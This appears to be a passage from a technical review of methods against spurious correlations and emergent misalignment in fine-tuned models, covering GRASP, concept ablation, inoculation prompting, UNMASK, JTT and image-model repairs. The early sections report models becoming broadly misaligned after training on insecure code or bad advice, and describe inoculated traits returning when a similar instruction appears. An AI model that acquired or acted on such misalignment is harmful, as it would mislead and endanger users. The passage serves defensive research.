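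They tested GRASP on three datasets:

| Fine-tuning data | Unwanted behaviour: standard | Unwanted behaviour: GRASP | Task score: standard | Task score: GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% misaligned | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 2.7% misaligned | 0.5% | 2.28 out of 5 | 2.28 out of 5 |
| Right-leaning financial posts | 0.473 political lean | 0.397 | 0.77 out of 5 | 0.99 out of 5 |

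GRASP's strongest result is on insecure code. In a 32-billion-parameter model trained to write vulnerable code, it eliminated misaligned answers while preserving nearly all of that ability. With incoherent answers also counted, the misaligned share fell from 59.1% to zero.

The medical test used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and its task score measured how closely the model's answers followed the instructions behind the bad advice. The 2.7% is only about 20 of 800 answers, so the size of the reduction is uncertain. A version that removed the same direction from the model's activations during training left more misalignment (1.3%) but scored higher on the task (2.85).

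For the political test, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues selected 3,407 financial posts from Reddit, of which 70% leaned right and the rest were neutral. They then measured the model's lean on unrelated political subjects, from 0 for left to 1 for right. The original model scored 0.336, and GRASP reduced the drift from that score by more than half. But the original model scored 1.69 for the substance of its financial advice, and fine-tuning made the advice worse with or without GRASP, so this is a poor test of whether the method preserves what a model learns.

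### When the task is simple

If the task is simple, the strongest direction may be the task itself. For example, if someone fine-tunes a model only to answer in Spanish, GRASP might block the Spanish. If the trait pulls four times as hard as the task and the task is spread over 25 directions, the guaranteed match is 1 − 2/(4 × 5) = 0.90, ignoring noise. If the task has a single direction, the guaranteed match is only 0.50. If the two also pull equally hard, the formula gives −1, so nothing is guaranteed.

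Gilligan-Lee and colleagues regard the loss of the guarantee as an advantage, because they then do not claim that the method has found a spurious trait. But the algorithm removes the strongest direction whether or not the guarantee holds. They suggest checking that the strongest direction is much stronger than the next strongest. In the medical and political models, it was on average 2.3 and 2.8 times as strong, respectively. A simple task could produce the same gap, so the check can show that one direction dominates but not that it is spurious.

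Retraining gives better evidence. Removing the direction from the insecure-code model left the task almost intact, so the direction mostly represented something other than the task. However, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose all three datasets for their varied tasks and did not test a simple task. They also advise developers to inspect the direction and judge whether it is worth removing, which requires some of the examination the method was meant to avoid.

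### Interventions that need the trait named

Some methods alter training in similar ways but require someone to identify the unwanted trait first. *Concept ablation fine-tuning* (CAFT), by Casademunt and colleagues, finds a direction $v$ in a model's activations that stands for an unwanted concept. It removes that direction from the activations $a$ throughout fine-tuning:

$$a\leftarrow a-(a\cdot v)\,v$$

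where $v$ has length 1. The model then can't use the concept to reduce its loss, but it also can't use the concept where the task legitimately needs it. In the comparison by Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, one version of CAFT left 0.5% of answers misaligned and scored 84.8% on insecure code. A second left 2.4% misaligned and scored 87.3%.

Suppressing a named trait may not keep working as training continues. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also blocked gradients along a direction derived from answers labelled as aligned or misaligned. Misalignment was 0.6% after one pass through the data but 3.3% after two, apparently because the model had learned the same behaviour through other directions.

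*Inoculation prompting* changes the training prompts instead. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait during training, then leave it out when the model is used. They trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new questions in English, often in capitals.

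Their explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere. To test this, they first taught a smaller model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then worked about as well as naming Spanish directly. The effect was weaker in a similar test with Alice, who wrote in capitals.

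The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets. One of them contained only unusual tastes in art and music, so reading it would not have suggested this instruction. The researchers knew which trait to name because they had seen how models behaved after training on that dataset. An instruction that only said the model wrote code for users did not have this effect on models trained on the insecure-code data.

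Results on other models are less consistent. Kaczér and colleagues found that the same kind of instruction reduced misalignment from harmful legal advice only from 25.3% to 16.5%. Steering the model towards an "evil" direction during training, a related method that also names the trait, reduced misalignment to 1.0%. But in reinforcement learning on mathematics, steering at the same strength lowered accuracy from 90.7% to 38.3%, while inoculation prompting did not lower it.

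*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that developers of leading models already use inoculation prompting. In the paper's test on the unusual tastes, adding examples where the model describes itself worked better than inoculation prompting, but increased the training data by up to 50%. The inoculated trait can return when a later instruction resembles the one used in training. Tan and colleagues found that an instruction about the security of the model's code could bring back broad misalignment, although that instruction contained no request for bad behaviour and had not appeared in training.

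## Data inspection compared with training-side intervention

To compare the two approaches fairly, researchers would have to apply both to the same model and training data, and choose the settings for both with the same information. Few published comparisons do this. For text, Ravuru and Srivastava come closest. Their method, UNMASK, covers every step from inspecting the data to retraining the model. They test it against standard training and Just Train Twice (JTT), which uses a first model's errors without examining what the examples contain.

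### UNMASK from discovery to repair

UNMASK first gives GPT-4o 5,000 training examples, without their labels, in batches of 40. For each batch, GPT-4o proposes up to five patterns, such as the premise and hypothesis sharing more than two words, and writes each as a line of code that is true or false of any example. UNMASK runs the code on the batch, a second language model (Qwen3-32B) checks for mistakes, and GPT-4o corrects them. On MNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and 172 remained after UNMASK dropped faulty code and near-duplicates.

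UNMASK takes the ten highest-scoring patterns among those that pass its statistical tests. The score combines the strength of the link between pattern and label, the share of the label's examples that have the pattern, and how often the pattern predicts the right label. UNMASK discards any pattern that occurs in more than 90% of a label's examples, which nearly excluded word overlap, a well-known shortcut in MNLI that occurs in 88.5% of entailments.

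To test whether a trained model exploits a pattern, GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern. Code then confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new version without seeing the original label. A pattern counts as exploited if the trained model's probability for the label associated with it falls by more than 3 points on average and the drop is statistically significant. A person checked 100 accepted rewrites and found that 94 had kept their correct label.

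Finally, for each exploited pattern, UNMASK groups the training examples by label and by whether the pattern is present, which gives six groups on MNLI. It draws equally from the groups, pools the examples drawn for all the patterns, and retrains the model on them.

The table shows half of the ten patterns, of which BERT exploited nine and RoBERTa six:

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Drop in BERT's probability (points) | Exploited by |
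|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 | Both |
| The hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 | Both |
| The hypothesis contains a negation | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 6.8 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 | Neither |

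The negation rule covers 21 words, including "not" and contractions such as "don't". Its odds ratio of 2.86 is the same figure Ravuru and Srivastava quote elsewhere for "never" alone.

BERT may well exploit the pattern in the last row, although the paper takes that row as evidence that a model can ignore a strong correlation. Only 27 rewrites were usable for this pattern, and BERT's average drop was larger than for two patterns that passed. By the paper's own calculation, the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of this size.

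GPT-4o's training data may also include some of the many papers about shortcuts in MNLI, so finding these shortcuts is weaker evidence that the discovery stage works than finding unknown ones would be.

On two collections of film reviews, UNMASK found words such as "stupid" and "superb" that were strongly linked to the label. Thirteen of these patterns occurred often enough to test, and BERT exploited none of them. This result is correct in the sense that sentiment words are core features, but a long review usually contains several of them, so the others could keep the prediction the same when one is removed.

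Ravuru and Srivastava also searched RewardBench 2, a test for reward models that pairs better and worse responses to the same prompt. In one section, responses of more than 300 words were usually the worse ones (odds ratio 6.4). In the mathematics section, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" was associated with the better response (odds ratio 22.7). In the safety section, responses that refused a request involving personal information were always the better ones (odds ratio 161), but refusing may be the right response to such requests, which would make it a core feature. They had no reward model to test, so these results are only correlations. In a section on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical tests.

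### UNMASK and Just Train Twice on MNLI

The most successful repair on MNLI was a *product of experts*. A small model predicts the label from the patterns alone, and training multiplies its probabilities by the main model's. The main model therefore gains little from learning what the patterns already predict. The version in the table also gives more weight to rare combinations of pattern and label. HANS, the test set where judging by shared words often fails, is balanced, so guessing scores 50%.

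| Method | HANS, BERT | HANS, RoBERTa | MNLI worst group, BERT | MNLI worst group, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 52.4% | 74.5% | 62.1% | 71.3% |
| JTT | 58.2% | 72.5% | 62.5% | 70.1% |
| Retraining the whole model on UNMASK's groups | 56.8% | 76.7% | 68.6% | 74.0% |
| Product of experts with UNMASK's patterns | 65.0% | 78.6% | 73.2% | 77.0% |

The product of experts lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy on MNLI by at most 1.2 points. JTT lowered BERT's accuracy on SNLI, a similar dataset, from 80.1% to 75.4%.

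All the methods used the same two language models and training data, and each figure averages three runs. But the methods received different information. Three of UNMASK's ten patterns describe word overlap, which HANS tests, while JTT had only the first model's errors. JTT might also have done better with other settings, since it raised worst-group accuracy on MNLI by almost 5 points in its developers' tests but hardly changed it here.

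UNMASK's advantage for BERT is less clear on the HANS pairs where the shortcut fails. Average accuracy across the three kinds of these pairs was 5% with standard training, 31% with JTT and 37% with the product of experts. JTT did better than the product of experts on one kind, where the hypothesis is a continuous part of the premise (26% compared with 19%).

A repair can fail even when it uses the right patterns. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which retrains only the last layer, lowered BERT's worst-group accuracy on MNLI from 62.1% to 37.9% when it used UNMASK's groups.

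### Different sources of groups on CivilComments

DFR worked much better on CivilComments, the collection of toxic and harmless comments. Ravuru and Srivastava measured accuracy in 16 groups, made up of toxic and harmless comments that mention each of eight identities. To isolate the value of discovery, they kept BERT, the data and the retraining method the same and changed only how they found the patterns:

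| Source of the patterns | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 59.0% | 92.6% |
| Word statistics | 64.8% | 90.4% |
| Language model's proposals, unfiltered | 65.1% | 89.7% |
| Word statistics with UNMASK's filter | 68.2% | 90.5% |
| UNMASK | 71.8% | 91.0% |

The ten words with the highest pointwise mutual information were all insults, while UNMASK's patterns covered six of the eight identities, missing only "male" and "female". Kirichenko and colleagues reported 70.1% for DFR with hand-labelled groups, but in a separate experiment, so UNMASK has matched hand labels only approximately.

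Some of the improvement over standard training is probably unrelated to identities. Toxic comments are rare in CivilComments, and DFR's equal groups make them as common as harmless ones. Even the insult patterns raised worst-group accuracy by 6 points. LaBonte and colleagues reached 77.6% with class balancing alone, although their result also comes from a separate experiment. UNMASK's lead of 3.7 points over filtered word statistics is the fairest measure of what its discovery adds.

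Testing whether the model exploited each pattern contributed little to this repair. Worst-group accuracy was 70.7% when Ravuru and Srivastava used all ten patterns that had passed the statistical tests, and 71.8% when they left out the one that failed a stricter editing test. This difference is smaller than the variation between runs.

The ranking reversed with a product of experts, where word statistics gave a worst-group accuracy of 69.3% and UNMASK gave 66.0%. For all eight identities, UNMASK's version was more accurate on harmless comments but less accurate on toxic ones, so it raised fewer false alarms and missed more abuse. Average accuracy over the 16 groups differed by less than 0.6 points between the methods, so the ranking depends mainly on which group happens to be the worst.

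Ravuru and Srivastava left JTT out of this comparison because BERT made errors on only about 3% of the training comments, too few for JTT to learn from. JTT's developers had reported 69.3% on CivilComments. That result differs from UNMASK's best by 2.5 points, but the two come from separate experiments, so the difference is weak evidence about which method is better.

### Image repairs with very few exceptions

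In their reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender controlled the starting model more strictly, training one small image network (a ResNet-18) for each dataset and applying all five repairs to it. They made most of the training sets deliberately difficult. Each of these had 800 images, with only eight in each rare group that contradicted the spurious correlation, and the 200 validation images included only two from each such group.

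In the symmetric versions, the spurious feature matched the label in 98% of each class. In the asymmetric versions, it appeared in half of one class and almost none of the other. One dataset, of ovarian follicles, had a natural correlation between follicle size and growth stage.

Group DRO and DFR used the true groups. So did two methods that first find the direction in the network's activations that stands for the spurious feature. P-ClArC removes this direction. RR-ClArC trains the network further with a penalty on its sensitivity to the direction $v$:

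$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\left(\nabla_a f(a)\cdot v\right)^2$$

where $f(a)$ is the network's output given activations $a$.

The fifth method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), uses no group labels. An image generator alters each picture until the network changes its answer, and a teacher then judges whether the correct label has changed. If it hasn't, the network was relying on something irrelevant, and the altered picture joins the training set with its original label. The table gives the average accuracy over the four groups:

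| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
| Smiling faces (watermark spurious), symmetric | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Blond hair (gender spurious), symmetric | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| Cancer in tissue (hospital's colour cast spurious), symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
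| Cancer in tissue, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |

CFKD did best on six of the nine dataset versions. However, its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on a version of the data without the spurious correlation. This gave CFKD information that the other methods lacked.

DFR's developers recommend retraining on images the network has not seen, but Delzer and Bender gave it 32 images from the training set so that every method would have the same data. The network already classified nearly all of them correctly, so retraining changed little. On the follicles, where DFR had 372 images and the network still made mistakes, DFR gained 10 points.

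Few developers would have the true groups, so Delzer and Bender repeated the experiments with groups from Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). SpRAy makes a heatmap of the areas that influenced each prediction and clusters images with similar heatmaps. It produced usable groups for only five of the nine dataset versions, and for most of those, a person had to draw the clusters by hand. On the smiling faces, only six of the 30 images it put in one rare group belonged there.

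In some of the cases where SpRAy failed, it found other features that may have been spurious in these small samples. It separated tissue images with a black bar from those without, and sorted the blond-hair pictures by background colour. Nobody had labelled these features, so the researchers could not measure whether correcting for them would help.

Tuning was unreliable throughout. A group with two validation images can only have a measured accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%. RR-ClArC's average accuracy on the symmetric squares was 7 points higher with SpRAy's groups than with the true ones, although the two sets of groups were almost identical.

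None of the five repairs is purely a training-side intervention, because each requires either groups or a teacher. The study therefore shows how well different repairs work once a diagnosis is available, but not whether a developer could fix the model without a diagnosis.

### Repairing a frozen model by naming the feature

Many developers use a large pretrained model as it is and train only a small classifier on its embeddings of the images. Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, tested repairs that alter these embeddings. RoboShot and PRISM ask a language model which attributes are likely to be spurious, given only the names of the classes. PRISM-mini is a simpler version of PRISM, and FairerCLIP relies on the developer to name the attribute. All of them used the same frozen CLIP model, and the researchers tuned every method.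 The table shows worst-group accuracy with a linear classifier on the altered embeddings:

| Method | Who names the spurious feature | UrbanCars | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | Nobody | 38.7% | 73.7% |
| PRISM | Language model | 3.2% | 64.8% |
| RoboShot | Language model | 8.1% | 63.6% |
| FairerCLIP | Developer | 8.1% | 60.9% |
| PRISM-mini | Language model | 11.3% | 70.6% |
| The researchers' own method | Nobody | 81.2% | 80.0% |

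All four established methods did worse than no repair. On UrbanCars, where the background and a second object both match the car, this is partly because the language model has no access to the data. It can predict that city cars appear in cities, but not which objects the makers of UrbanCars pasted beside them. This result is evidence against guessing correlations from class names, but not against inspecting the training images.

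When the researchers supplied the true names of both features, worst-group accuracy rose to 17.7% with PRISM and 21.0% with PRISM-mini, still well below 38.7%. Mertia and colleagues note that the directions for the two features overlap, with a cosine similarity of 0.58. Removing one direction therefore leaves about 81% of the length of the other, which the classifier can still use. This remainder can't fully explain the low accuracy when a method removes both directions. Mertia and colleagues also suggest that removing several directions can destroy information about the class itself.

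The result depends on the type of classifier. When developers instead assign each image to the class whose written description has the most similar embedding, worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars is 0% without repair, 58.1% with FairerCLIP and 61.3% with SEM, which alters only the embeddings of the descriptions. Naming spurious features from class names can also work when there is one intuitive spurious feature. On a collection of images of sports and other actions, each usually photographed in its typical setting, PRISM raised the linear classifier's worst-group accuracy from 70.4% to 81.7%.

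Their own method looks for spurious features in the embeddings without naming them. It selects pairs of training images from different classes whose embeddings are unusually similar. In UrbanCars, 94.8% of the 986 selected pairs shared a background or a second object, compared with 18.1% of all pairs from different classes. The method then learns a linear transformation that pushes these pairs $P$ apart and pulls together a set $Q$ of dissimilar pairs from the same class:

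$$\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P}\max(0,\,s_{ij}-m_P)+\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{(i,j)\in Q}\max(0,\,m_Q-s_{ij})$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of images $i$ and $j$ after the transformation. The margins $m_P$ and $m_Q$ set how far the pairs move. In one test, worst-group accuracy was 48.4% with pushing alone, 6.5% with pulling alone and 83.9% with both. The approach assumes that images from different classes look alike for spurious reasons. A mislabelled image would also resemble the images of its true class, so the method would push it away from them.

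Replacing CLIP with DINOv3, a pretrained model that learned from images without text, raised worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars almost as much as repair did. Without repair, worst-group accuracy was 38.7% with CLIP, 62.9% with SigLIP, which is similar to CLIP, and 80.7% with DINOv3, each from a single run. CLIP with repair reached 81.2%.

### Larger models and larger training sets

If some pretrained models are so much better than others, the cause might simply be their size. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. They matched images to written descriptions of the classes, without any further training. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means that larger models (or models with more training data) always scored higher:

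| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models often have newer designs and better data, so the researchers also compared models of different sizes from the same family, with the same training data and image settings. In 26 such comparisons, scaling up raised ImageNet accuracy by an average of 2.6 points but lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.6 points on CelebA and 4.2 on UrbanCars. The UrbanCars results varied widely, with 12 increases and 13 decreases. In one family, worst-group accuracy fell from 82.4% to 34.4% with the first increase in size, then recovered to 50.4% with the second.

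One reason may be that larger models make better use of context. Model size correlated with accuracy at 0.52 on UrbanCars images where both spurious features matched the car, but at only 0.16 where neither did. The amount of training data correlated with accuracy almost equally in both cases (0.53 and 0.54).

Sarridis and colleagues conclude that carefully selected training data also helps. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered collection, averaged 78.7% accuracy on the worst group in UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. The researchers attribute the whole difference to filtering, but the two sets of models also differ in architecture. Their other results are less favourable to filtering. Models trained on about a billion examples averaged 62.0% whether or not the collection was filtered, although the filtered collection went with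 much higher ImageNet accuracy (77.3% compared with 54.0%).

The wording of the class descriptions also affects the result. With 80 standard templates, the correlation between model size and UrbanCars accuracy was 0.19 instead of 0.05. These models weren't trained on the tasks, so the study doesn't show what happens after fine-tuning on biased data. In that setting, LaBonte and colleagues found that larger models helped if the classes were suitably balanced.

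### Comparisons that change several things at once

Most tables of competing methods combine figures from different papers. Vitry and colleagues, for example, compare their repair for frozen models, which reached 63.8% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds, with published results of 86.7% for JTT and 92.9% for DFR. They used a ResNet-18, while the published results came from the larger ResNet-50. Their method and DFR each improved on the original network by about 18 points, but their network started much lower, so even these gains are not strictly comparable.

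Tables can also misstate the supervision a method received. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) lists JTT among the methods that use no group labels for training or validation and gives it 86.7% on Waterbirds, but JTT needed group labels for tuning to reach that score. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) mixes published figures with the researchers' own runs. It reports results from the point in training with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. Choosing that point requires group labels, even for methods the paper lists as using none. The paper also gives group DRO 86.5% on Waterbirds, while Vitry and colleagues list 91.4%.

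The comparisons in this table control more of these differences:

| Comparison | Model | Training data | Tuning and outside information |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNMASK and word statistics on CivilComments | Same | Same | Same retraining method, but UNMASK also uses language models |
| UNMASK and JTT on MNLI | Same | Same | Different, since only UNMASK's repairs use named patterns |
| Five repairs on small image datasets | Same | Same for the network, with extra data for CFKD's teacher | Different, and unreliable with two validation images per rare group |
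| Repairs of frozen CLIP on UrbanCars | Same | Same | Researchers tuned each method, but some depend on names for the features |
| Vision-language models of different sizes | Same family | Same | Same descriptions and no task training |

No experiment here directly compares data inspection with training-side intervention while holding everything else fixed. The cleanest test of inspection, the CivilComments experiment, compares two ways of inspecting data, and the comparison of model sizes, which is the cleanest test of a training-side intervention, includes no inspection.

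### Supervision and computing costs

UNMASK needs no group labels, but it relies on a language model's judgement of what a task logically requires. One full run on MNLI cost $9.54 in fees, about three-quarters of it for rewriting examples and checking the rewrites. Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the discovery stage with an open model for about $3 in 32 minutes, and the model proposed nine of the original ten patterns. The same rewrites can be used to test the patterns on any classifier.

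CFKD requires far more work. It generates four altered versions of each image, so a human teacher would have to judge 4,000 images for a dataset of 1,000. It also requires training an image generator first, and it needed the most computation of the five repairs. Group DRO took up to two hours on 800 images, while DFR needed only a few passes through its small dataset.

Class balancing needs only the class labels and adds almost no computing time. Switching to a different pretrained model also takes the developer little computing, since someone else has already trained it. But the developer still needs group labels or a suitable test set to choose well. Three of the models that Sarridis and colleagues tested scored between 83% and 85% on ImageNet, yet their worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars ranged from 31.2% to 86.4%.

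### Unnamed and multiple spurious features

Training-side methods have an advantage when nobody can describe the spurious feature. UNMASK can't find a topic, a writing style or an imbalance between the labels, because its code can check only surface properties of one example at a time. Mertia and colleagues' similar pairs show that inspection doesn't always require a description of the feature, although a person would still have to look at the pairs to learn what they have in common.

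Both approaches have difficulty with several spurious features at once. Seo and colleagues made a version of CelebA in which smiling people were mostly young women and the others mostly older men. Their tagging method identified both gender and age. Learning from Failure, which gives more weight to examples that are hard for a biased model, raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 51.1% but reduced accuracy on ordinary test images from 96.6% to 62.2%. A variant did worse than standard training on both measures, with 34.8% on the worst group and 38.2% on ordinary images.

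### Auditing the diagnosis and the harm from mistakes

UNMASK's output is ten lines of code that anyone can read and run on new data. On CivilComments, a reader can see that one line detects insults such as "idiot". Removing insults lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points, the largest effect of all, so BERT clearly uses them. But an insult is often what makes a comment toxic, so a developer may want the model to keep using insults. The developer has to decide, because the test for exploitation only measures whether the model uses a feature. JTT produces a list of misclassified examples, which takes more work to interpret, and a larger pretrained model provides no explanation.

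The harm from a wrong diagnosis depends on the repair. Ravuru and Srivastava deliberately corrected a film-review model for eight sentiment patterns that it did not exploit. DFR barely changed its accuracy, from 92.1% to 91.9%. Erasing the patterns' directions from the model's internal representation reduced accuracy to 72.2%, because the model needs that information to recognise sentiment.

Errors in the group assignments can also make a repair harmful. In Delzer and Bender's experiments on the asymmetric tissue images, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 75.6% with the true groups but lowered it to 38.6% with the groups from SpRAy. Only about two-thirds of the images that SpRAy placed in one of the large groups belonged there.

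Training-side methods can do similar harm when their assumptions fail, and they give the developer no stated diagnosis to check. In the MNLI experiments, JTT improved BERT's performance on HANS but worsened RoBERTa's. When Ravuru and Srivastava then used the models to sort news articles by topic, without further training, JTT instead lowered BERT's accuracy by 12.6 points and raised RoBERTa's by 9.0.
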